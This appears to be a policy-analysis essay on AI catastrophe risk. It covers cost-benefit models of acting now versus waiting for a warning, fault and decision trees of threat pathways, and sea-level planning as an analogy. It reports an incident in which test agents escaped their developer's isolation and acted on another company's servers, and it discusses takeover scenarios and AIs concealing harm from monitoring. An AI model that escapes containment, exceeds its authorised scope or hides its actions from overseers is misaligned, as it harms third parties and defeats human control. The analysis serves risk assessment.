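Suppose a government can adopt one safety measure, either now or after a warning event. The measure costs C and removes a share e of the risk of a catastrophe that would do damage L. As in the Bayesian update for the breach, p is the probability that a catastrophe is coming, w is the chance of a warning event if it is, and f is the chance of a warning event if it isn't. The chance that the government adopts the measure in time after a warning event is r.

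A government that acts now pays C whatever happens, and with probability p it avoids a loss of eL:

value of acting now = peL − C

If the government waits, the measure helps only when a catastrophe is coming, a warning event happens first and the government responds in time. The government then gains eL − C. But a warning event can also happen when no catastrophe is coming, and a government that responds to it pays C for nothing:

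value of waiting = pwr(eL − C) − (1 − p)frC

Both values are relative to never adopting the measure. Take p = 0.05, w = 0.6 and f = 0.3, as before, and add e = 0.5, L = 1,000, C = 10 and r = 0.5. The units could be billions of dollars. All of these inputs are invented. Acting now is worth

0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 15

For waiting, imagine 1,000 possible worlds again. A catastrophe is coming in 50 of them, 30 of those have a warning event, and in 15 the government responds in time and gains 490. Of the 950 safe worlds, 285 have a warning event, and in half of those the government spends 10 unnecessarily. The average over all the worlds is

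(15 × 490 − 142.5 × 10) / 1,000 ≈ 5.9

Waiting saves the government 8.4 on average, because it pays for the measure in only 157.5 worlds instead of all 1,000. But the measure is missing or late in 35 of the 50 worlds that need it, which loses 17.5 of protection.

Setting the two values equal gives the probability above which acting now is better:

p = C(1 − fr) / (eL(1 − wr) + rC(w − f)) = 8.5 / 351.5 ≈ 2.4%

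### The inputs that decide the result

| Inputs changed | Acting now | Waiting | Acting now is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5.9 | 2.4% |
| f = 0.06 | 15 | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| r = 0.9 | 15 | 10.7 | 3.1% |
| w = 0.95 | 15 | 10.2 | 3.2% |
| w = 0.95 and r = 0.9 | 15 | 18.4 | 9.3% |
| C = 40 | −15 | 1.2 | 9.6% |

The value of f has little effect here, although it strongly affected what we could conclude from the breach. People who disagree about whether the agents' behaviour was alarming can therefore still agree on whether it is safe to rely on the next warning.

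The result depends mainly on the price of the measure, the starting probability, and w and r together. At a starting probability of 5%, raising only w or only r is not enough to justify waiting. With w at 0.6, for example, waiting would be worth only 11.9 even if the government were certain to respond in time. Anyone who wants to wait to save money therefore has to believe both that a warning will probably come and that people will probably act on it.

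The response to the breach suggests that r depends heavily on who has to act. OpenAI paused training within weeks, while Congress was still debating months later. Waiting is therefore more reasonable for a measure that a company can take by itself than for one that needs a new law.

Committing to a measure in advance might raise r, and in the model an increase from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 4.7 to the value of waiting. So even a government that has decided to wait could sensibly spend up to 4.7 on preparation, almost half the cost of the measure.

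Someone who sets w at 0.95 expects a warning in nearly every dangerous world, so they have to take a warning seriously when one comes. If the breach was such a warning, Bayes' rule raises their estimate from 5% to 14%, above the 9.3% at which acting becomes better than waiting. To keep waiting and be consistent, they would have to explain why the breach was not the kind of event they were waiting for, and that explanation is much more convincing if they described that kind of event beforehand.

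The model leaves out Hanson's point that an incident teaches people how to design a better measure. If the government could remove 80% of the risk after an incident instead of 50%, waiting would be worth 10.4, still less than 15. If r were also 0.9, it would be worth 18.8. But the model also leaves out the damage that the warning event itself does, and it subtracts nothing for measures that come too late. Including these would lower the value of waiting.

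### How much to spend: Jones's estimate

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used more realistic quantities. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones also points to COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although he does not claim that this was the right amount.

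In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. The baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if Jones counts one future generation as large as the present population.

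These shares look too high given the paper's own inputs, at least in the March 2025 version. Over ten years, 15.8% of GDP comes to about $134,000 per person. The risk falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The shares seem too high because the calculation compares ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption.

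A direct comparison is more modest. One year of spending at 1% of GDP costs $850 per person and, at the effectiveness Jones assumes, removes about 0.35% of the risk:

0.35% × 1% × $10 million ≈ $350

So the baseline does not justify the expense. With a risk of 5%, the same spending buys about $1,700 of protection and is worth it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is several per cent or safety research is a few times more productive than Jones assumed. Both are plausible, but nobody has shown that either is true. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones said he could not give the exact right number.

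Jones also asks how much to spend rather than when to start. His model contains no warning event, so it cannot show whether a government should wait for one.

### How fast to adopt: Acemoglu and Lensman

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies timing by modeling an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes it less likely.

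In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance has fallen to

0.2 × e^(−20/20) / (0.2 × e^(−20/20) + 0.8) ≈ 8.4%

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. Under these assumptions the economy should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one.

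If growth is 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Surprisingly, a more capable technology should be adopted more slowly in the model, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because faster growth puts more of its benefits in the distant future, where a short delay matters little.

Private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

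This option value argument favors early precaution because it is an argument for delaying adoption. It depends on society learning about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say this may be wrong, and that society may learn more by trying the technology in a few sectors. If harms appear only in use, slow adoption also delays their discovery, so it makes sense to adopt the technology faster wherever mistakes are easy to reverse. Their model covers adoption rather than development, so it does not apply directly to a developer whose agents escape from a test.

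### Work from 2026 on timing

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models regulators who learn both by waiting, which delays the benefits, and by letting the technology grow, which they cannot undo. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if a regulator does not know what the company knows, the safest policy is to cap how much the technology can grow in each period and revise the cap as evidence comes in.

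They do not say how strict the cap should be. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

Waiting is harder to defend if the dangerous period is short. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If development runs at full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual work in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. Gan supposes that a regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month and delay development by at most 12 months.

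Safety research would have to halve the danger of the final model 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of the company's computing power:

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

The regulator has 18 + 12 = 30 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy, and waiting for a warning during some of those 30 months leaves less room for error. The 75% is a judgement, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the result is a reason for caution about lead time, not a forecast.

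### Invented probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of AI catastrophe applies to every number above, and a result such as 5.9 looks more precise than it is.

One response is to try many guesses. Jones ran his model 10 million times, drawing the initial risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the other main inputs. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The problem with the spending total probably affects these figures too. Jones also had to choose the ranges, and the results will not persuade a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million, because they average over much larger risks.

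A government only needs to know whether p is high enough to make acting now better than waiting, not its exact value, and that threshold depends mostly on what the measure costs. With the original inputs, someone who accepts the 0.12% estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics should act now on any measure that costs less than about 0.5. If a measure costs 10, this sceptic should wait, but the concerned experts, who estimate 20%, clearly should act now. The two groups still disagree about expensive measures, but both have a reason to adopt cheap ones.

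### Losses that swamp the sum

If L is large enough, acting now is the better choice for almost any values of the other inputs. Raising L from 1,000 to one million lowers the break-even probability from 2.4% to 0.0024%.

The economist Martin Weitzman described a version of this problem for climate change in 2009. Suppose that a loss of 100 has a 1% chance, and that each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely than the one before. These losses add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the expected loss, which grows without limit. If each were 20 times less likely, they would add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the sum would never exceed 2. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail. When the tail is fat, the calculation depends almost entirely on extreme cases that nobody has data on.

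A government that followed such a calculation literally would have to give up nearly everything for a tiny reduction in risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly object to arguments that rest on the value of all future generations, because these would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

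Jones caps the loss by counting only people now alive, which keeps the sum finite. The cap is a moral choice, since it gives no weight to anyone born later. It also helps to look for extreme losses from precautions as well as from AI. Permanent surveillance set up to control AI could do enormous and irreversible harm, so a very large L does not justify every measure called a precaution.

### The benefits of AI

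Delaying AI may delay medicines and economic growth, and someone who dies waiting for a cure also suffers an irreversible loss. In the model, C includes these forgone benefits. With the original inputs, acting now is better than waiting only if C is below about 21.

In an earlier paper, Jones weighed the benefits by asking how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised growth to 10% a year. He found that if AI also lengthened lives, fairly large risks could be worth taking. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay extending that paper, also considers the possibility of pausing AI to work on safety and of growth from other sources, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

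The strength of this objection depends on the safety measure. Properly isolating a test environment delays few medicines, if any, but a long halt could forgo large benefits. Gan estimates that under one policy that meets both the risk limit and the deadline, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%.

### Rivals who do not wait

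If one company or country slows down, a competitor may simply take the lead. This lowers e in the model, because the danger continues elsewhere. At a 5% probability, a measure that costs 10 is worth taking only if it removes at least 20% of the risk, and one company's restraint might not remove that much.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect using the same scenario. Three competing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and lower that chance to 4%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. Gan expects that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

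Whether a company stops when its rival does depends partly on how quickly it can see that the rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that share a risk of disaster. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each prefers to stop if the other does. They stop at a definite point if each can see at once that the other has stopped, but if they find out too slowly, both may go on until disaster strikes. Trust also matters, because a company that believes its rival will never stop has little reason to stop first.

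This is a good argument for common rules and ways to verify them. Because these take time to negotiate, it is better to start early. It is a weaker argument against precautions that reduce a company's own accidents. If OpenAI had isolated its tests properly in July, Hugging Face would have been safe from OpenAI's agents, whatever other developers were doing.

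## Drawing a decision tree of AI threats

The model of acting now or waiting used one number, p, for the chance that a catastrophe is coming. Two people who disagree about p can make little progress, because p covers everything that might go wrong and each may have something different in mind. A decision tree splits p into specific routes to harm, divides each route into steps that people can examine one at a time, and marks where somebody could intervene.

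### From a threat profile to a tree

Drawing the tree starts with a threat profile, a description of one route to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each profile into three parts: the hazard (the potential source of harm), the event that releases it, and the consequence. For a cyberattack, the hazard is a model with hacking ability, the event is the attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. A flowchart then shows the steps between them and where measures could be applied.

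The best point to intervene depends on the route. If a superintelligent system suddenly took over, little would work afterwards, so Chin puts nearly all the measures before such a system exists. In a gradual loss of control, AI displaces workers until people can no longer support themselves. Society wants the capable AI that causes this, so most of the measures have to deal with the effects of that AI.

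Chin's takeover scenario comes from a work of fiction, and none of the profiles includes probabilities. A profile can support a probability only if its steps are specific enough for an observer to tell whether they have happened. "AI escapes human control" is too vague, but "agents under test run commands on another company's servers" is specific enough.

Engineers have two standard ways to turn a profile into a tree. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe in a reactor, and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to its possible causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it have to occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), both methods were first used on a large scale in the *Reactor Safety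 Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

Each step then gets a probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. For a step such as "outside defenders fail", this means estimating how often they fail against an intruder that has just beaten the developer's own isolation. That rate is probably higher than their failure rate against ordinary criminals.

The last step is to add the choices and their costs, which turns an event tree into a decision tree. To solve the tree, the analyst works backwards from the end, adds the cost of each option to the expected loss after it, and keeps the option with the lowest total. A choice belongs at a given point only if someone could actually make it there. For example, a branch on which OpenAI shut down its agents during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have been useless, because OpenAI had not yet noticed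 the attack.

### One path over one year

Suppose that a developer tests agents that are good at hacking, and consider a single year. The numbers are invented. The chance that agents take unauthorised action on a large scale is 0.3. If they do, the developer's internal containment fails with probability 0.1. If it fails, the outside response, which covers everything that victims, cloud companies and governments do to stop the agents, also fails with probability 0.1. If that happens, the damage is irrecoverable with probability 0.2. The whole path has a probability of

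0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0006 = 0.06%

Out of 10,000 such years, agents would act without authorisation on a large scale in 3,000. They would get past internal containment in 300 of those, the outside response would fail in 30, and 6 would end in irrecoverable damage.

The Hugging Face breach went two steps down this path. Large numbers of agents acted outside their scope and OpenAI's isolation failed, but Hugging Face locked the agents out. With these probabilities, an incident that gets that far has a 2% chance of ending in irrecoverable damage (0.1 × 0.2). However, many of the agents had already stopped for unknown reasons, so the breach is weaker evidence than it seems that outside responses work.

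Now suppose an incident shows that internal containment fails half the time. The other three numbers stay where they were, and the path becomes five times as likely:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.003 = 0.3%

If irrecoverable damage counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss rises from 0.6 to 3 a year. Restoring containment to its old standard is worth up to the difference, 2.4 a year.

This is more useful than revising p. People who disagree about how far the breach should move p can still agree that the isolation leaks. Because the incident changed one specific step, it also suggests a particular measure.

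Whether a single incident can raise a step from 0.1 to 0.5 depends on what the 0.1 was based on. If agents had attacked the isolation ten times and got out once, another escape would make it 2 in 11, or 18%. It would take eight escapes in a row to reach half:

(1 + 8) / (10 + 8) = 50%

If the 0.1 was a guess that deserves no more weight than one observation, a single escape is enough:

(0.1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 55%

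A developer that has never counted attempts to breach its isolation is much closer to the second case, and should expect its first serious incident to change its estimate a great deal.

Adding the choices turns the path into a small decision tree. Suppose that after the incident, restoring the isolation costs 1 a year. For another 1, the developer can halve the failure rate of the outside response, for example by agreeing with cloud companies on whom to call and what they will switch off.

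| Measures | Cost | Probability of the path | Expected loss | Cost plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Restore isolation | 1 | 0.06% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Improve outside response | 1 | 0.15% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0.03% | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Restoring isolation alone is the best choice. The better outside response saves 1.5 while the isolation leaks, but only 0.3 once the isolation works again, so one cannot value the measures on a path separately and add up the results. While the isolation leaks, each improvement in the outside response is also worth five times as much as before the incident. If isolation will take a year to repair, it may be sensible to pay for a better response in the meantime.

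### Trees that researchers have drawn

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one threat, an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people in every respect and then causes a global catastrophe. In their tree, this happens only if six conditions all hold: such a system is possible, somebody builds the first version, containment fails, people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

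Five boxes beside the tree show interventions, with arrows to the steps they would affect. The interventions are review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, restrictions built into the AI, and the use of some AIs to police others. An intervention can have several arrows because it may work better at some steps than at others. For example, a review board might easily find a large dedicated project but miss a system that emerged from the internet.

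Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they consider many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In some places they do not even know how the steps combine, and there they draw a gate labelled "AND/OR?". One such gate covers four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into the first version. If any one of the four would be enough to make the system safe, all four have to fail before the system is unsafe. If safety needs all of them, one failure is enough. Suppose that each fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of an unsafe system is then either

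0.2^4 = 0.16%

or

1 − 0.8^4 = 59%

A better estimate of the 20% would do little to close that gap. It is also easy to choose the wrong logic gate. Barrett and Baum write at one point that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but they then explain it as requiring both failures.

Their tree covers only self-improving superintelligence, so the Hugging Face breach would appear on it at most as evidence about containment. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, drew a wider map showing the hypotheses behind several arguments about AI risk and how those hypotheses depend on one another, mainly to find where people disagree.

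A newer map, from the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, leaves the numbers to its users. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains that the team wanted a structure that people could accept whatever they believed about AI, so it relies on a rule of probability that nobody disputes:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E if A) + P(not A) × P(E if not A)

E is the catastrophe, and A is the set of possible worlds in which AI makes E more likely. The map splits those worlds by whether the danger comes mostly from one AI or several, whether a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger, and whether that AI expects the danger to occur.

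The website also calculates which disagreements matter. In one example, one user gives a world with several dangerous AIs a 10% chance of catastrophe, and another gives it 15%. If the first user accepted the 15%, their overall estimate would rise by 2.2 percentage points. This implies that the first user puts the chance of such a world at 44%, because 2.2 / 5 = 0.44. If they thought such a world very unlikely, the same disagreement would barely change their overall estimate.

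Readers complained that the map covers what an AI expects but not how quickly AI will improve, whether current safety techniques will keep working, or whether governments will take the risk seriously. These complaints are fair if the map is meant to guide decisions, since it contains no choices. But what an AI expects is more relevant to a decision-maker than the critics suggest. An AI that causes harm by mistake has no reason to hide the evidence, so ordinary monitoring might catch it, whereas one that expects the harm might conceal what it is doing.

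*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries and explains why they do not transfer directly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but a modern AI model cannot be divided this way and may fail in ways nobody anticipated. For example, a tree that listed the known weaknesses of OpenAI's package service would have missed the flaw through which its agents reached the internet. A broader step, such as "agents get out by some route", would have covered it.

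Assessors using the framework examine what an AI system can do, what it knows, and which tools and access it has. They trace paths from these features to possible harms, and from harms back to the features that would allow them. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as "between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand", and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. This takes longer than entering numbers on a website, but it lets other people check the reasoning.

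Jackson and colleagues compare two methods that produce more detailed estimates. The first takes a single scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and estimates how AI changes the frequency of attempts, their success rate and the damage from each success, then multiplies the resulting figures. It is good for identifying which step of an attack to block. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which any event can influence several later ones, to estimate whether a system has crossed a risk threshold. It can represent causes shared by several steps, but the number of estimates it needs grows quickly. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2^5 = 32 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

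### Agreeing on the threats

Every tree depends on which routes to catastrophe someone chooses to include, and researchers who agree that AI could cause human extinction disagree about how it could happen. Someone who draws a tree with only a sudden takeover by one system will see little value in measures against a gradual loss of control.

The Existential Risk Observatory is working with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute on *Solving the Right Problem*, a project that aims to bring researchers closer to consensus on these routes, which it calls threat models. The project begins with a systematic literature review to find out what threat models exist and how people classify them. By May 2026 it had publicly preregistered its protocol, posted a list of candidate documents and asked researchers to suggest others. It was still screening the documents and had no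 results.

The review excludes documents that discuss only remedies and take the threat for granted. This makes sense for a catalogue of threats, but a catalogue is only the first part of a decision tree. Researchers who agree on every possible route could still disagree about how likely each one is, and someone would still have to add the choices and their drawbacks.

The project will also need to decide what counts as consensus. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate study, counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of the ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of the median and more than half were on the median itself. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries for the study, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).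 The study used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again.

This rule is looser than it sounds, because if the median is 3, every rating from 2 to 4 counts as agreement. If the ratings were probability bands that each covered a factor of ten, the rule would accept three neighbouring bands, so two experts could differ almost a thousandfold and still count as agreeing. That might still be good enough to choose between measures, but publishing only the median would be misleading.

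The parts of a better tree exist in separate proposals. Barrett and Baum show how to attach interventions, and Wisakanto and colleagues show how to record broad bands and the reasons for them. The Existential Risk Observatory is looking for agreement on the routes. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models side by side, as climate scientists do. A better tree could combine all four with ranges that experts negotiate, as sea-level planners do for melting ice sheets, but none of the four proposes the full combination.

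### How trees mislead

A tree adds up only the routes that somebody thought of. Probably nobody had drawn the one in which agents break into another company to fool a check that did not exist. While drawing their map, Herrington's team found that they had barely considered powerful, well-meaning AIs that make mistakes. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that routes may be missing by putting a box marked "other" at several levels of their tree, but somebody still has to assign a number to each box.

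Jackson and colleagues therefore warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to justify a measure. If the risk from one path is enough to justify better isolation, other paths that pass through the same isolation strengthen the case. But a low total doesn't establish that a system is safe, because the missing paths may be the dangerous ones.

Steps can also fail together. In the example, the outside response failed 10% of the time, a figure that someone might take from experience with ordinary intruders. An agent that has beaten its developer's isolation is probably also good at avoiding outside defenders, and a developer that has not noticed the escape cannot warn anyone. If the outside response fails 40% of the time once containment has failed, the original path is four times as likely:

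0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24%

This can change the decision as well as the estimate. If isolation leaks and the outside response fails 40% of the time, doing nothing has an expected loss of 12. Restoring isolation brings the total of cost and loss down to 3.4, halving the outside response's failure rate brings it to 7, and doing both brings it to 3.2. Doing both is now the best choice, whereas the earlier table favoured isolation alone.

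Most current models still assume that their steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at avoiding detection too. Modellers assume independence partly because modelling the dependencies takes so much work. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45.

A long chain can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps with a probability of 80% each give

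0.8^10 ≈ 11%

If someone splits each step in two and people again answer 80% every time, the result drops to about 1%, even though the actual risk is the same. Each half-step would need about 89% to keep the total unchanged, and people do not reliably make that adjustment. Carlsmith's 2022 report multiplied the probabilities of six steps to reach about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and he later raised the figure to more than 10%. One reason to be cautious about any such estimate is that slightly underestimating the probability of every step makes the total much too low.

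A tree can also bias the estimate upward. If it has 20 separate routes to disaster and people feel obliged to give each at least 1%, the total comes to at least about 18%, even if most of the routes are far-fetched. For bias in either direction, a useful check is to estimate the probability of some later step directly, without working through the earlier ones, and find out why the two answers differ.

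Finally, a tree can produce a precise answer from vague inputs. Suppose each of the four numbers in the example could be three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be from 0.0007% to 4.9%, a factor of 81 either way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a reasonable range is a factor of about nine either way, from 0.007% to 0.5%. Herrington's website offers both calculations and recommends the second, but the first is safer when the same people guessed all the numbers, because people who are optimistic about one number are likely to be optimistic about the others.

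The *Reactor Safety Study* had this problem. A 1978 review concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved a small coolant leak and operator mistakes. Although the study had overstated the certainty of its numbers, its tree had correctly shown both to be major contributors to the risk.

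Jackson and colleagues recommend building several imperfect models and comparing them, because agreement between models with different assumptions is more convincing than the result of one detailed model. The analogy with climate science and weather forecasting is limited, because forecasters can give more weight to the models that best predicted last week's weather, while nobody can score models of AI risk on catastrophes that have not happened.

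Different models may produce the same ranking of measures even when their estimates of the loss differ. In the example after the incident, restoring isolation beats improving the outside response whether the two safeguards fail independently or together, although the expected loss from doing nothing is 3 in one case and 12 in the other. A board that can fund only one measure this year could choose isolation without knowing which figure is right.

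## How sea-level planners agree on ranges and set triggers

Sea-level planners, like people who model AI risk, have to prepare for something nobody has observed, in their case the rapid collapse of a large ice sheet. They disagree about how likely it is, but governments have accepted a common set of ranges for sea-level rise, and England's Environment Agency has tied about £10 billion of work on London's flood defences to measured water levels.

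### How the IPCC agrees on a statement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments, relies on volunteer scientists to assess published research rather than doing its own. Each assessment cycle takes five to seven years. The physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment, published in 2021, had 234 authors and drew on more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts and governments commented on the drafts.

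The authors also write a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*). A government can object to a sentence, but the authors have to confirm that any new wording agrees with the underlying chapters. Approval is slow and gives every government a chance to soften the text, but it also makes the summary hard for any government to disown afterwards.

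Two sets of words have fixed meanings. The first expresses likelihood. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The second expresses confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree about it.

In 2001 the IPCC's guidance still tied confidence to probability, so "medium confidence" meant 33% to 67%. Later guidance separated the two, because a probability can come from a model that few people trust. If a model gives a 5% chance of a flood but half the field rejects the model, a report can give the 5% figure and add "low confidence" to show that the model is disputed.

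In a scenario where carbon dioxide emissions roughly double by 2050, the Sixth Assessment gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, above the 1995–2014 average. That range includes only processes understood with at least medium confidence. The report separately states that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out, because ice sheets might break up in ways that models represent poorly. It labels this case low confidence and does not estimate its probability.

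The report's figure of 1.01 metres is the top of its "likely" range, not the worst case. "Likely" leaves up to a 34% chance that the rise falls outside the range, and if that is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of a rise above 1.01 metres could be as high as one in six. London's defences have to withstand a storm tide that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, so a one-in-six chance is far too large for planners to leave out.

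Critics of consensus forecasts see a more basic problem than careless reading. As Lempert and colleagues describe their argument, the people who supply an agreed prediction have an incentive to sound more certain than they are when policy rests on it. The separate 2-metre case partly answers this criticism by putting the tail in the summary, where governments can see it, though a reader in a hurry will still take away the likely range.

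### Testing and weighting the experts

When models are unreliable, planners can ask experts, though some experts judge their own uncertainty much better than others. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber et al., 2019) used a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which tests the experts before combining their answers.

The 22 ice-sheet experts met in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. They first answered questions from their field whose answers the organisers already knew. For each quantity, they gave a median, a low value they thought the truth had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding.

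Suppose there are 20 test questions. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 1 true answer should fall below the low value, 9 between the low value and the median, 9 between the median and the high value, and 1 above the high value. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow and might have 5 true answers in each of these four groups. An expert who judges uncertainty well would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests, so the method gives the overconfident expert practically no weight. It also rewards narrow ranges, so no one can score well just by making every range very wide.

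The experts then estimated how much ice Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would lose, and how likely heavy losses in one place were to coincide with heavy losses in another. With 5°C of warming by 2100, the weighted median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. With 2°C of warming, the two figures were 26 and 81 centimetres.

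After adding glaciers and the expansion of warming water, Bamber and colleagues estimated a total rise of 0.79 to 1.74 metres at 5°C of warming, using the middle 66% of the probability. The comparable range in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The two ranges differ most at the high end, by 73 centimetres. The experts' 90% range went up to 2.38 metres. The IPCC later drew on the study for its low-confidence case.

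The test is a good way to find people who know how much they don't know. A good score is weaker evidence that they can foresee a collapse, because the questions are about things somebody has already measured. The experts have also read the same papers, so an influential paper that is wrong may mislead all of them in the same direction, and no weighting of their answers can correct that.

### Whether planners should act on the tail

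In 2016 the climate scientists Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. In their model, Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100. Planners in California and elsewhere soon adopted high-end projections influenced by this work.

William Lipscomb, David Behar and Monica Morrison think they did so too early. In *Responses to Community Comments*, their reply to critics, they argue that a scientific claim can justify near-term action, such as building a sea wall, only if several independent lines of good evidence support it with at least medium confidence. A diverse group of experts should make that judgement openly. Otherwise, they warn, governments may waste scarce money and damage the credibility of climate science.

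The climate scientist Robert Kopp objected that the first draft by Lipscomb and his co-authors in effect told planners to ignore whatever was deeply uncertain. The IPCC calls something deeply uncertain when experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Lipscomb and his co-authors revised the paper to say that planners can use low-confidence science to stress-test a plan and to keep long-term options open. Kopp suspected that their real objection was to putting low-confidence figures into methods designed for well-founded probabilities, and they largely agreed.

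Jeremy Bassis, who studies glaciers, pointed out that no model had predicted the sudden break-up of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf, and that there is very little evidence for any of the rules models use to simulate when ice breaks off. A strict standard of evidence might therefore disqualify the ordinary projections too. Lipscomb and his co-authors replied that the IPCC's medium-confidence projections meet their standard, which is true but doesn't address Bassis's point about surprises.

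The two sides disagree less than they seem to when a decision can be split into steps. A low-confidence estimate of 2 metres of sea-level rise is a good reason to build today's wall on foundations that could support a higher one, though not to build a 2-metre wall now.

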